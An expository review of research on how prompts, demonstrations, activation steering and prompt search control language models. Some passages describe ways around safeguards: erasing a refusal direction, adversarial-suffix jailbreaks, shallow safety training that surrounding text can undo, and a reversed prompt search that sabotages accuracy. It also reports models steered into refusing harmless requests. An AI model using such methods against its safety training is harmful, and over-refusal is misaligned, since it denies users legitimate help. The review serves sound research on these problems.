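Instructions activate some model components that examples do not. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both written instructions and examples of the same tasks. Of the 20 most important attention heads for each, only 7 were the same in Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, although in some cases adding the same vector twice worked equally well. A monitor that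 detects a task from the heads that examples activate could therefore miss the same task when a user asks for it in an instruction.

### Examples and steering change the same odds

Function vectors are a form of activation steering, since the researcher adds a vector to a hidden state. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and examples both change the odds a model gives to a concept, such as a persona. Steering changes the odds the model starts from, and examples add evidence. With slightly different symbols, their formula is

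$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + a\,m + g\,N^{c}$$

Here *b* is the starting value, *m* is the strength of the steering vector and *N* is the number of examples. The researchers fit *a*, *b*, *g* and *c* to the model's behaviour. Because *c* is below one, each new example has less effect than the one before.

The following table uses invented values: *b* = −7, *g* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, with steering that adds or subtracts 2.

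| Examples | Steering away from the persona | No steering | Steering towards the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 25 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 49 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 81 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

In this case, steering changes the number of examples needed to reach even odds from 49 to either 25 or 81. As examples are added, the persona stays rare for a long stretch and then becomes dominant fairly quickly.

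Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on two other models of similar size. They used five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, each with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, with answers that fitted the persona. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Its predictions of how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one correlated with the actual numbers at 0.97.

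This result suggests that safety training gains more by making a persona rarer than the earlier estimate implied. When each demonstration doubled the odds, cutting the prior odds a thousandfold raised the number of demonstrations needed from 10 to 20. With the invented values here, the same cut raises it from 49 to about 193, though a long enough prompt still succeeds.

The good fit does not prove that the network itself calculates these odds. Bigelow and colleagues fitted average behaviour on questions with two possible answers. Steering had a clear effect only in one or a few layers, and very strong steering broke the pattern. In another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

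### Steering only the start of a reply

Activation steering often changes the hidden state at every token the model writes, while a prompt is fixed before the reply begins. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could also stop early. They proved that if an attention head meets a certain condition and everything else stays fixed, adding the right vector to one existing token changes the head's output exactly as an extra prompt token would. The proof covers one layer at a time and does not show that a steered model and a prompted model behave alike over a whole reply. In their measurements on OLMo 3 7B, the match also became less accurate as they added more prompt tokens or steered more positions.

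Their experiments used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: safe answers to harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a maths problem. They steered the last prompt token alone, that token and the next four, or every token from there to the end of the reply. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on exam questions or on the maths problems.

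Steering only one or five tokens often gave most of the control of continuous steering, with less loss of accuracy. In the maths tasks, the model still tended to write its final answer in the chosen format, even after reasoning at length without further steering. Ordinary prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, a format the models may already prefer. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over the plain answer format, which goes against that preference.

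Zhu and Zhu suggest that the effect may last because the steering changes a hidden state that persists, or because it changes the first few words, which then become context for the rest. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### One direction for refusing, or several

A hidden state is a vector with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in activation space is a particular way for it to change. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' average hidden states on harmful requests with those on harmless ones. They treated the difference as a candidate direction for refusal and tested it in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

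"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on one component, or direction, of the hidden states in chat models. Erasing this direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The first result indicates that these refusals need the direction, and the second that the direction can produce a refusal by itself.

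Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes, jailbreaks that add text after a request, weaken the direction's signal as it passes between tokens. An attacker can therefore use the prompt alone to weaken the same signal that the laboratory intervention targets.

Later researchers questioned whether one direction fully explains refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, and requests beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions differed considerably. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

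Adding any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Simply strengthening refusal therefore has a serious drawback as a safety measure, because the model also turns away legitimate users.

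Erasing the direction for safety refusals had a narrower effect. Models still refused about 30–50% of the requests they should decline for reasons other than safety, such as incomplete questions.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, made a similar distinction between refusals that come from safety training and refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the assistant to decline everything. In models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, they found several directions that could each control safety refusals alone. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. Interventions based on safety refusals also did little to stop a model from following an instruction to refuse.

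An operator's instruction to refuse may therefore depend partly on different mechanisms from trained refusal, and could still work when trained refusal fails. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing hidden states, which does not show whether the instruction would hold against jailbreaks.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model complied while still representing the request as harmful. Safety training may therefore have taught the model to recognise a dangerous request without making its refusal robust.

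These experiments require access to hidden states, so researchers run them on open models. The two 2026 studies of refusal directions used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Adding a large vector may also put a model into a state that no prompt produces, so the effect may differ from what normally happens. Joad and colleagues therefore treat their interventions as evidence that a direction is relevant to refusal and do not claim to have found the full cause.

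### Why context can change a refusal

The refusal signal forms while the model processes the whole prompt, including any text around the harmful request. That text reaches the last hidden state through the same attention heads as the request. It can draw attention away from the request, or strengthen or weaken the refusal signal.

Refusals are even more sensitive to context because each token in a reply builds on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues argued that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of the output. If so, the rest of the reply depends heavily on whether the model begins with an apology or an answer.

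In their prefix steering experiments, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a request for help making a dangerous drug. The model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a complete refusal without further steering. This shows that brief steering can start a lasting refusal, but it does not prove that safety training itself works only at the start.

A simple calculation shows how much the depth of safety training could matter. Suppose a model begins 99% of its replies to some harmful request with a refusal, and completes 99% of the refusals it begins. When it starts to comply instead, it switches to a refusal only 10% of the time. Overall, it refuses about 98% of the time. Now suppose some other text in the prompt lowers the chance of an opening refusal to 50%. The overall refusal rate falls to about 55%, even though the model still completes 99% of the refusals it begins. If training had taught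 the model to switch to a refusal in 80% of the replies that start badly, the same prompt would lower the overall rate only to about 90%. Ordinary tests, without the added text, would hardly reveal this difference because both models would refuse at least 98% of the time.

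## Experiments on how precisely prompts steer

A prompt can change a model's output a lot without producing what the user asked for. Suppose a user wants a story that is 30% formal, scored by a program that gives a casual text message 0% and a stiff official letter 100%. Here, reachability means that some allowed prompt produces a story near 30% from a given starting text, and controllability means that this is possible from any starting text. Neither guarantees calibration, which means that the story's score is close to whatever percentage the user requests.

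A model that generated stories of random formality, regardless of the request, would eventually reach every level from every starting text, but it would be useless to someone who wanted 30% formality.

### A dialogue as a control process

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GENCTRL*, give a method for estimating reachability and controllability without access to a model's internals. They describe a conversation as

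$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1}, \dots, x_0;\; u_{t-1}, \dots, u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting text, and $x_t$ is the model's reply at turn *t*. The function *h* scores the reply, for example for formality. Each control input *u* is a whole user message instead of a single token, and the tester chooses the range of possible messages.

Nobody can try every message, so the method samples them. The tester divides the possible scores into *N* bins and counts a bin as reachable if at least a share *p* of conversations end in it. A single conversation misses such a bin with probability at most 1 − *p*, and *m* conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of missing at least one of the *N* bins is therefore at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives

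$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

The first term is there because *m* conversations cannot fill more than *m* bins. With 10 bins and both δ and *p* at 0.05, the second term is about 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough to find every reachable bin with 95% confidence, whatever the model. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies to approximate the model's true range. In 200 runs of the procedure, 104 samples met the guarantee, though about 40 would have been enough.

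To estimate controllability, the tester repeats the procedure from *k* starting texts and keeps only the bins reached from all of them. A second theorem gives the number of starting texts:

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of starting texts that may fail, ε limits how much of the final set may be included by mistake, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. For the formality test, Cheng and colleagues used 61 starting texts and 204 conversations from each, or 12,444 in total. They needed 204 conversations per text instead of 104 because all 61 estimates have to be right at once.

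A bin that fails this test may still be reachable with an unusual prompt, since the guarantee covers only bins that at least 5% of the sampled conversations reach. The test for controllability is also stricter than its definition. With α at 0.1, a level should count if at least 90% of starting texts can reach it. But if 95% can and the rest never do, a random sample of 61 starting texts would include at least one failure about 96% of the time, and the method would drop the level. Cheng and colleagues say their estimate never leaves out a level that belongs in the set, but in this case it usually would.

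### Formality, length and even numbers

Cheng and colleagues tested three small models trained to follow instructions: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each conversation began with an unrelated opening written by another model. The user then asked for a story with a randomly chosen percentage of formality, and a trained classifier scored the reply. If the score didn't match the request, the user's next turn gave the requested percentage and the score, and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. This went on for up to five turns. In half the set-ups, the first request also included five example sentences, labelled from 0% to 100% formal.

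Without examples, all three models leaned towards formal text and none was fully controllable within five turns, although the controllable range grew during the conversation. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. Five examples in a single turn achieved more than five turns of feedback without examples for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but less for SmolLM3-3B.

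Success at one task did not predict success at another. The table gives the share of the requested range that each model could reach from all the starting texts, with five examples and five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0% to 100% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
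| An even or an odd number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When asked for a particular average word length, Qwen3-4B often gave stock sentences, such as one about a cat on a mat. SmolLM3-3B scored zero for even and odd numbers because neither kind was reachable from every starting text, although the model usually gave the kind requested.

Calibration was often poor even where coverage was good. In a related test on image generators, two models covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. On formality, Qwen3-4B did best, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given examples and feedback. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. Larger models in the family covered more of the range, but their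 calibration mostly stopped improving well before 14 billion parameters.

Feedback sometimes brought Qwen3-4B close to the target. When asked for 25.65% formality, it first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24%. But in many conversations the model overshot the target and did not settle on it. In one, the target was 96.31% and the first reply scored 99.72%. Told that this was too formal, the model wrote an order to proceed somewhere "at once". It then changed the ending to "immediately", to "without delay" and back to "at once", and every version scored above 99.6%.

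*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) proposes making AI systems reliable the way engineers make aircraft reliable, by measuring a system's behaviour as it runs and correcting it. This kind of correction works in a thermostat because it has a predictable effect on the temperature. In these conversations, the model's error could be measured, but telling the model about it did not have a predictable effect.

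The formality test is also somewhat unfair to the models. Few people could write a story that is exactly 96.31% formal, and the right answer depends on the classifier's private scale, which only the examples and feedback reveal. Cheng and colleagues give no human score for comparison. Still, the length of a string is not a matter of opinion, and the models had trouble with that too. (A token often contains several characters, so counting characters may be harder for them than it looks.)

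### Side effects of ordinary requests

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of request people usually make, such as "slightly more formal". It asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. Fixed formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request called for changes to three of these properties, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same. The main test had 64 texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. The evaluation grouped scores into the same broad bands as the wording, so it did not penalise models for the vagueness of "slightly".

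Chang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. Miscalibration is changing the right property by the wrong amount, and a side effect is changing something the user did not ask to change. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, a miscalibration of 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. Formality also rose by 0.3. The side effect is this unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$, which gives about 0.71.

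That result is close to typical. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side effect of any model, at 0.718. Larger models had less miscalibration, but their side effects were barely smaller. GPT-4.1 had the smallest median distance between the goal and the rewrite, at 0.429, compared with 0.770 for random choices.

Some of these side effects follow a pattern. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to make a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal as well, although the formulas allow one to change without the other. Its median error was 0.404 when the request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, as in a request for difficult but casual prose.

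Newer results also show a bias towards formal text. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports scores that combine success at the requested style with relevance to the question. Averaged over nine models, plain prompts scored 99.2% for formal style and 41.5% for informal style.

### Asking for a particular word

Prompts work much better when the target is concrete. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested requests at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the model had to express something general, such as enthusiasm. At the middle level it had to do so in a certain way, such as with celebratory emphasis, and at the narrowest it had to include a specific word, such as "hooray". Another model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on the requested quality, on following the user's question and on fluency.

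On Gemma-2-9B, prompting had a combined score of about 3 at all three levels, while the same model without steering scored 0.81 overall. Activation steering did about as well as prompting at the broadest level but much worse at the narrowest. One method fell from 2.76 to 0.07, and the best fell from 2.94 to 1.72. The pattern was similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

This is consistent with the formality results, because "fine-grained" means different things in the two studies. A model told to write "hooray" can copy the word from the instruction, whereas a model told to be 30% formal has nothing to copy and must turn a number into many small choices of wording.

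*RealControlBench* (2026) compares prompting with methods that change a model's internal states on more practical tasks, including tool use, reasoning and safety awareness. Across three models, no method was consistently best, and prompting remained a strong baseline. Some methods produced more of the desired behaviour but made the model less accurate at its task. High control scores are therefore of little use unless the tester also measures task accuracy.

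### People prompting towards a known output

A disappointing output can have two causes. Either the model cannot produce what the user wants, or it can and the user fails to get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, write the total shortfall as the sum of the two:

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{\left(r^*_X - r^*_S\right)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\left(r^*_S - r(h)\right)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

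Here $r^*_X$ is the user's satisfaction with the best conceivable output, $r^*_S$ with the best output the model can produce, and *r*(*h*) with the output they actually get. If these are 10, 9 and 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. Improving only what the model can produce would recover at most one of the five missing points.

To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues chose targets that the model had already produced. For the language test, they had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style and tone. They then showed a person the original headline and this target, and gave them five attempts to get the same model to produce the target. The prompts could use words from the original headline but not from the target, since otherwise the person could dictate the answer. The test covered 118 headlines, 62 participants and five models, including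 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Separate raters said they would be "very satisfied" with the result only about 17% of the time. Practice over the five attempts didn't help. Raters judged the last headline closer to the target than the first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

A larger study tested ten image generators with 277 participants and 554 target images. Raters were dissatisfied with 60% of the images, and the last attempt beat the first 62% of the time. The researchers also had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without access to the target or any of the images. With the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people did. So about half of what looks like learning to prompt may come from having several tries.

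Poor descriptions by participants did not explain every failure. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target image better than it described the image the model had made from that prompt.

The language test is harder than most everyday prompting, where people may use any words they like and seldom need one exact headline. Random sampling also adds to the gap, since even the prompt that produced the target might give a different headline the next time. A low steerability gap is not enough to make a model good, because a model with only one possible output would have no gap. When Vafa and colleagues restricted the randomness of an image generator, people could steer it more accurately, but it could produce fewer of the images they might want.

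### Matching the views of a community

Other tests measure whether a prompt can make a model answer as a particular group would. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as parents and people who have chosen not to have children. For each pair, GPT-4o read comments from both communities on a shared topic. It then wrote example questions and answers in each community's voice, as well as multiple-choice questions that the two would probably answer differently. The benchmark has 5,552 of these multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A model scores a point when it picks the answer that GPT-4o assigned to the target community.

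Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with five kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with unrelated examples, the name of the community, 12 examples on the same topic, and those examples plus the name. The best models scored around 65%. Most did better with examples on the topic than with no context or unrelated examples. The two Claude models did best with just the community's name, which suggests they had already learned a good deal about these communities in training. Larger models in the same family usually scored higher.

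Results varied widely by subject. With examples on the topic, the top models scored over 70% on diet, religion and self-improvement, but all the models scored lower on music and technology. On abortion, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 81.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 28.1%, just above the 25% expected from guessing.

Chen and colleagues compare the models' 65% with a human accuracy of 81%, but the comparison is doubtful. Their account of the human study reports 0.815 as Cohen's kappa rather than accuracy. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, here between GPT-4o's answers and the combined answers of four people. For a choice between two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.815 means about 91% agreement. The people also chose between two options while the models chose among four, and the researchers left out subjects that the participants did not know. The real gap could be larger or smaller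 than 16 points.

The answer key reflects GPT-4o's reading of each community, which may favour models that resemble GPT-4o. It also allows only one correct answer per question, so it can't reflect disagreement among members. The test can show that a prompt moved a model towards the right community, but not whether the prompt moved it too far and produced a caricature.

Most of the detailed results come from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, or from commercial models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to the exact scores of the leading models of late 2026. The side effects are more likely to persist, since they barely improved with size among the models that Chang and colleagues tested.

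### Why searched prompts reach more than ordinary requests

These scores can be true even though the searches by Bhargava and colleagues nearly always found a prompt that made an article's actual next token the most likely one. The experiments allowed different prompts and set different targets.

The searches could use any string of tokens, including gibberish, whereas in the formality test without examples, only the number in the opening request changed. The searches also targeted a single token, while formality is a property of a whole passage.

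The standards of success also differ, because a search needs to find only one prompt that works, however strange. If one message in a million produces a certain output, a good search may find such a message, while 204 randomly chosen messages would include one only about 0.02% of the time.

Two studies give direct evidence that ordinary requests miss outputs a model can produce. Cheng and colleagues first checked by hand that some input could produce stories at the requested levels of formality, including the two extremes. They then found that the standard request often failed to do so. Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write four versions of each text and kept the one closest to the goal. This reduced the median error to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. The smaller model could already produce the better rewrites, but it rarely did so on the first try.

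Poor precision doesn't mean that a model will resist attack. A developer needs ordinary requests to work nearly every time, whereas an attacker can keep trying until one prompt succeeds and usually doesn't care about exact wording or tone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that testers could use just two bins, safe and unsafe. With δ and *p* at 0.05, their formula then requires only 72 conversations, but the guarantee covers unsafe replies only if they make up at least 5% of the total. To be equally confident of catching a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, a tester would need 3,688. Even then, the guarantee covers only the kinds of message the tester chose to sample, and an attacker can use others.

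## Experiments on what makes a model easier to steer

Ordinary requests often fail to elicit outputs that a model can produce. Developers have several ways to elicit more of them. Some require only a better prompt, while others require the model's token probabilities, hidden states or weights, which companies that sell closed models mostly don't share.

### More demonstrations, and better ones

Early models had room for only a handful of demonstrations in their context windows. Newer models can fit hundreds or thousands, and using that many is called many-shot prompting. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on many tasks with a large number of possible labels kept improving up to thousands of demonstrations.

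They compared many-shot prompting with retrieval and fine-tuning. Retrieval, in which a program picks suitable demonstrations for each question, did very well in short prompts but gained less as the number of demonstrations grew. Fine-tuning needed more data than many-shot prompting, but could outperform it when there was enough. The order of the demonstrations mattered less in long prompts than in short ones, although grouping those with the same label hurt performance.

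How much additional demonstrations help depends on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven open models on prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more demonstrations, while the gains in summarisation slowed. In science and symbolic reasoning, some models improved and others hardly changed. One likely reason is that a labelled example helps define a category, whereas the solution to one science problem may be of little use for the next.

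Many demonstrations can also offset biases from pretraining, according to earlier work summarised in *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). The Bayesian account predicts this, because enough evidence outweighs a low starting probability.

Many-shot prompting needs only text access, but it makes every request longer. Two thousand demonstrations of 50 tokens each add 100,000 tokens, which the model must process each time unless the provider stores the result of processing them.

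### System prompts and personas

A persona description is much shorter than a set of demonstrations, and its effect varies from model to model. *DIAL* (2026) tested seven personas, including a humorous one and an evil one, and used other models to score from 0 to 100 how strongly each reply expressed the persona. Describing the persona in the prompt raised Gemma-2-9B's average score from 12.0 to 92.5. Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.0 and Phi-4-14B only 64.3, partly because Phi-4 refused to play the evil character.

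*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that a model's default behaviour is often hard to override completely with a prompt, especially when the target is far from its training data. It strengthens the system prompt by running the model twice for each token, once with the wanted prompt and once with a default one, and exaggerating the difference. *DIAL* uses a close relative of this method, classifier-free guidance, which compares the model with and without an instruction:

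$$q_\alpha(y_t) \propto q_{\text{without}}(y_t)^{\,1-\alpha}\; q_{\text{with}}(y_t)^{\,\alpha}$$

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary prompting. A smaller α weakens the instruction and a larger one strengthens it. In the toy film example, the added sentence raised the probability of "terrible" from 5% to 50%. An α of 0.5 would give about 22%, and an α of 2 about 85%.

*DIAL* measured the effect on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. At α = 1.5, the share of prompts on which Gemma-2-9B met every requirement rose from 72.8% to 78.0%. The share rose from 53.4% to 64.7% for Ministral-8B and stayed at 72.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Text becomes less coherent when α goes above 2.

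Guidance requires the full next-token probabilities, and running the model twice slows generation. With guidance, a server running Gemma-2-9B produced text at 86% of its normal rate when handling one request at a time, and at 41% when handling 256 at once.

### Searching for a better prompt

A program can also write the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that learns from records of failed attempts. One of their test systems answers questions that require information from several documents. It runs a search, summarises what it finds and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that last step merely told the model to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA improves such a prompt in a loop:

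1. It selects a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. It runs the system on a small batch of training tasks and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads these records and proposes a revised prompt.
4. The system tries the same batch again with the revised prompt.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and tests it on a separate set of tasks. Otherwise it discards the prompt.

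The loop stops when the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set. Its prompt for the second search is a page of advice. According to this prompt, the first search often covers only one part of the question, so the query should look for the missing part. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

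GEPA's selection step can choose a prompt that doesn't have the best average score. If prompt A scores highest on two tasks and prompt B on a third, GEPA keeps both and picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, because B may contain a useful idea that A lacks. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule averaged 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always revising the current best prompt.

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, using an average of about 3,900 trial runs per benchmark. Reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per benchmark. But reinforcement learning scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 38% against GEPA's 32%. GEPA also gained less than two points on a test of unusual formatting instructions, perhaps because general advice helps little when every task has a different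 requirement. The starting prompts were simple, so a careful person might have achieved some of GEPA's gains by hand.

GEPA needs only text access and a way to score answers, so it also works on closed models. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B, reused unchanged, raised the same average to 62.0, so a developer can do much of the search on a cheaper model.

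The same loop can search for prompts that make a model perform worse. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found an instruction that mixed irrelevant trivia with the normal task description. The instruction cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

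### Training vectors instead of words

A soft prompt replaces the search for words with a search for numbers. A developer places *k* vectors, $P = (p_1, \dots, p_k)$, in front of the input, each the same size as the vector for an ordinary token. Given training pairs of an input *x* and a wanted output *y*, the developer then minimises the loss

$$L(P) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log q(y \mid P, x)$$

This loss is low when the model gives the wanted outputs a high probability. An optimiser repeatedly calculates how a small change to each number in *P* would affect the loss and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. This is easier than searching for words because numbers can change gradually, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token.

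Prefix-tuning minimises the same loss, but it trains two vectors for each added position at every layer. Attention uses one for scoring and averages the other into its output. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 positions has 81,920 trainable numbers. A prefix of the same length has about 5.2 million, still far fewer than the model's billions of weights.

Training either one requires examples and access to the model's internals, and the result works only on the model it was trained for. People also cannot read it to check what it does. The experiments on small transformers suggested that prefixes are better at selecting and combining existing skills than at adding new ones. Researchers also use soft prompts to extract training data from open models.

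### What post-training adds and takes away

Instruction tuning, the supervised part of post-training, teaches a model to act on a task description without demonstrations in the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 22 tasks with many correct answers each. Given only a description, base models produced a valid output less than 20% of the time, while versions with the usual post-training did so more than 70% of the time. Instruction tuning can also widen the gap between the effects of encouraging and restraining prompts, as in the Qwen3 experiment.

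But the post-trained models kept giving the same answers. In 100 attempts at each task, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B produced only about five or six different valid outputs on average. That is a problem for anyone who wants varied story ideas, or simulated survey answers that vary as much as real ones.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between using demonstrations to bring out an ability the model already has, such as translation, and using them to give it new information, such as how a particular person tends to answer survey questions. The second use, which they call in-context steerability, requires the model to keep several possibilities open and adjust their probabilities as examples arrive.

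Post-training often reduced models' in-context steerability but mostly preserved their general ability. Sorensen and colleagues made 76 comparisons across three model families on tasks that require in-context steerability. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of them and raised it in only 7. On general ability tests, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

Accuracy understates how much post-training damages a model's predictions of people's answers. Suppose 70% of a group answers "yes" to some question. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% and a model that gives it 99% both choose "yes", and both are right 70% of the time. But the average loss, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability of each actual answer, is 0.61 for the first model and 1.39 for the second. The second model's loss is higher because it gave "no" a probability of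 only 1%, and 30% of the group said "no". Gemma-3-12B showed a similar pattern when it predicted individual people's answers to a values survey. Post-training lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10.

One possible reason is that post-training concentrates on tasks with a single best answer, so the model learns to put nearly all its probability on one output. Post-training may also create expectations too strong for a few examples to override. Sorensen and colleagues suggested both explanations but did not test them.

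Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is further training on data with natural variation. It draws more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, poems and random draws of numbers. Each training sequence starts with a description *z*, followed by several input-output pairs from the same source in random order. For a sequence with *n* outputs, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log q(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j)$$

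The loss counts only the outputs *y*, so the model does not learn to write the descriptions or inputs. Before the first output, the model has only the description to guide it, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. For each later output, it can lower its loss by using the earlier examples. A fifth of the sequences have no description and leave the first output out of the loss, so the model must rely on examples alone.

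Sorensen and colleagues trained base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters this way and tested them on tasks from sources not used in training. The table gives averages over three model families. The first row shows the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Base model | Usual post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
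| Different valid outputs in 100 attempts, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid outputs in 100 attempts, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

On multiple-choice tests of in-context steerability, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss relative to the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it improved accuracy in only 3 and reduced it in 2. It therefore mainly improved how well the models' probabilities matched the data.

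The damage from post-training also seems largely reversible. When the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already gone through the usual post-training, the distance fell to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models.

The method requires access to the weights, and the resulting models did worse on general ability tests than models with the usual post-training. They also often ignored specific requirements, such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether a company could offer a model this steerable and still maintain its safety constraints.

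### Prompting against steering and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used direct comparison of these approaches. In each test, a model gets an ordinary instruction and a usually unrelated concept to work into its reply. In one training example, quoted in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), the instruction is to name minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling.

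Another model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, as happens with a reply that only repeats the word "casino".

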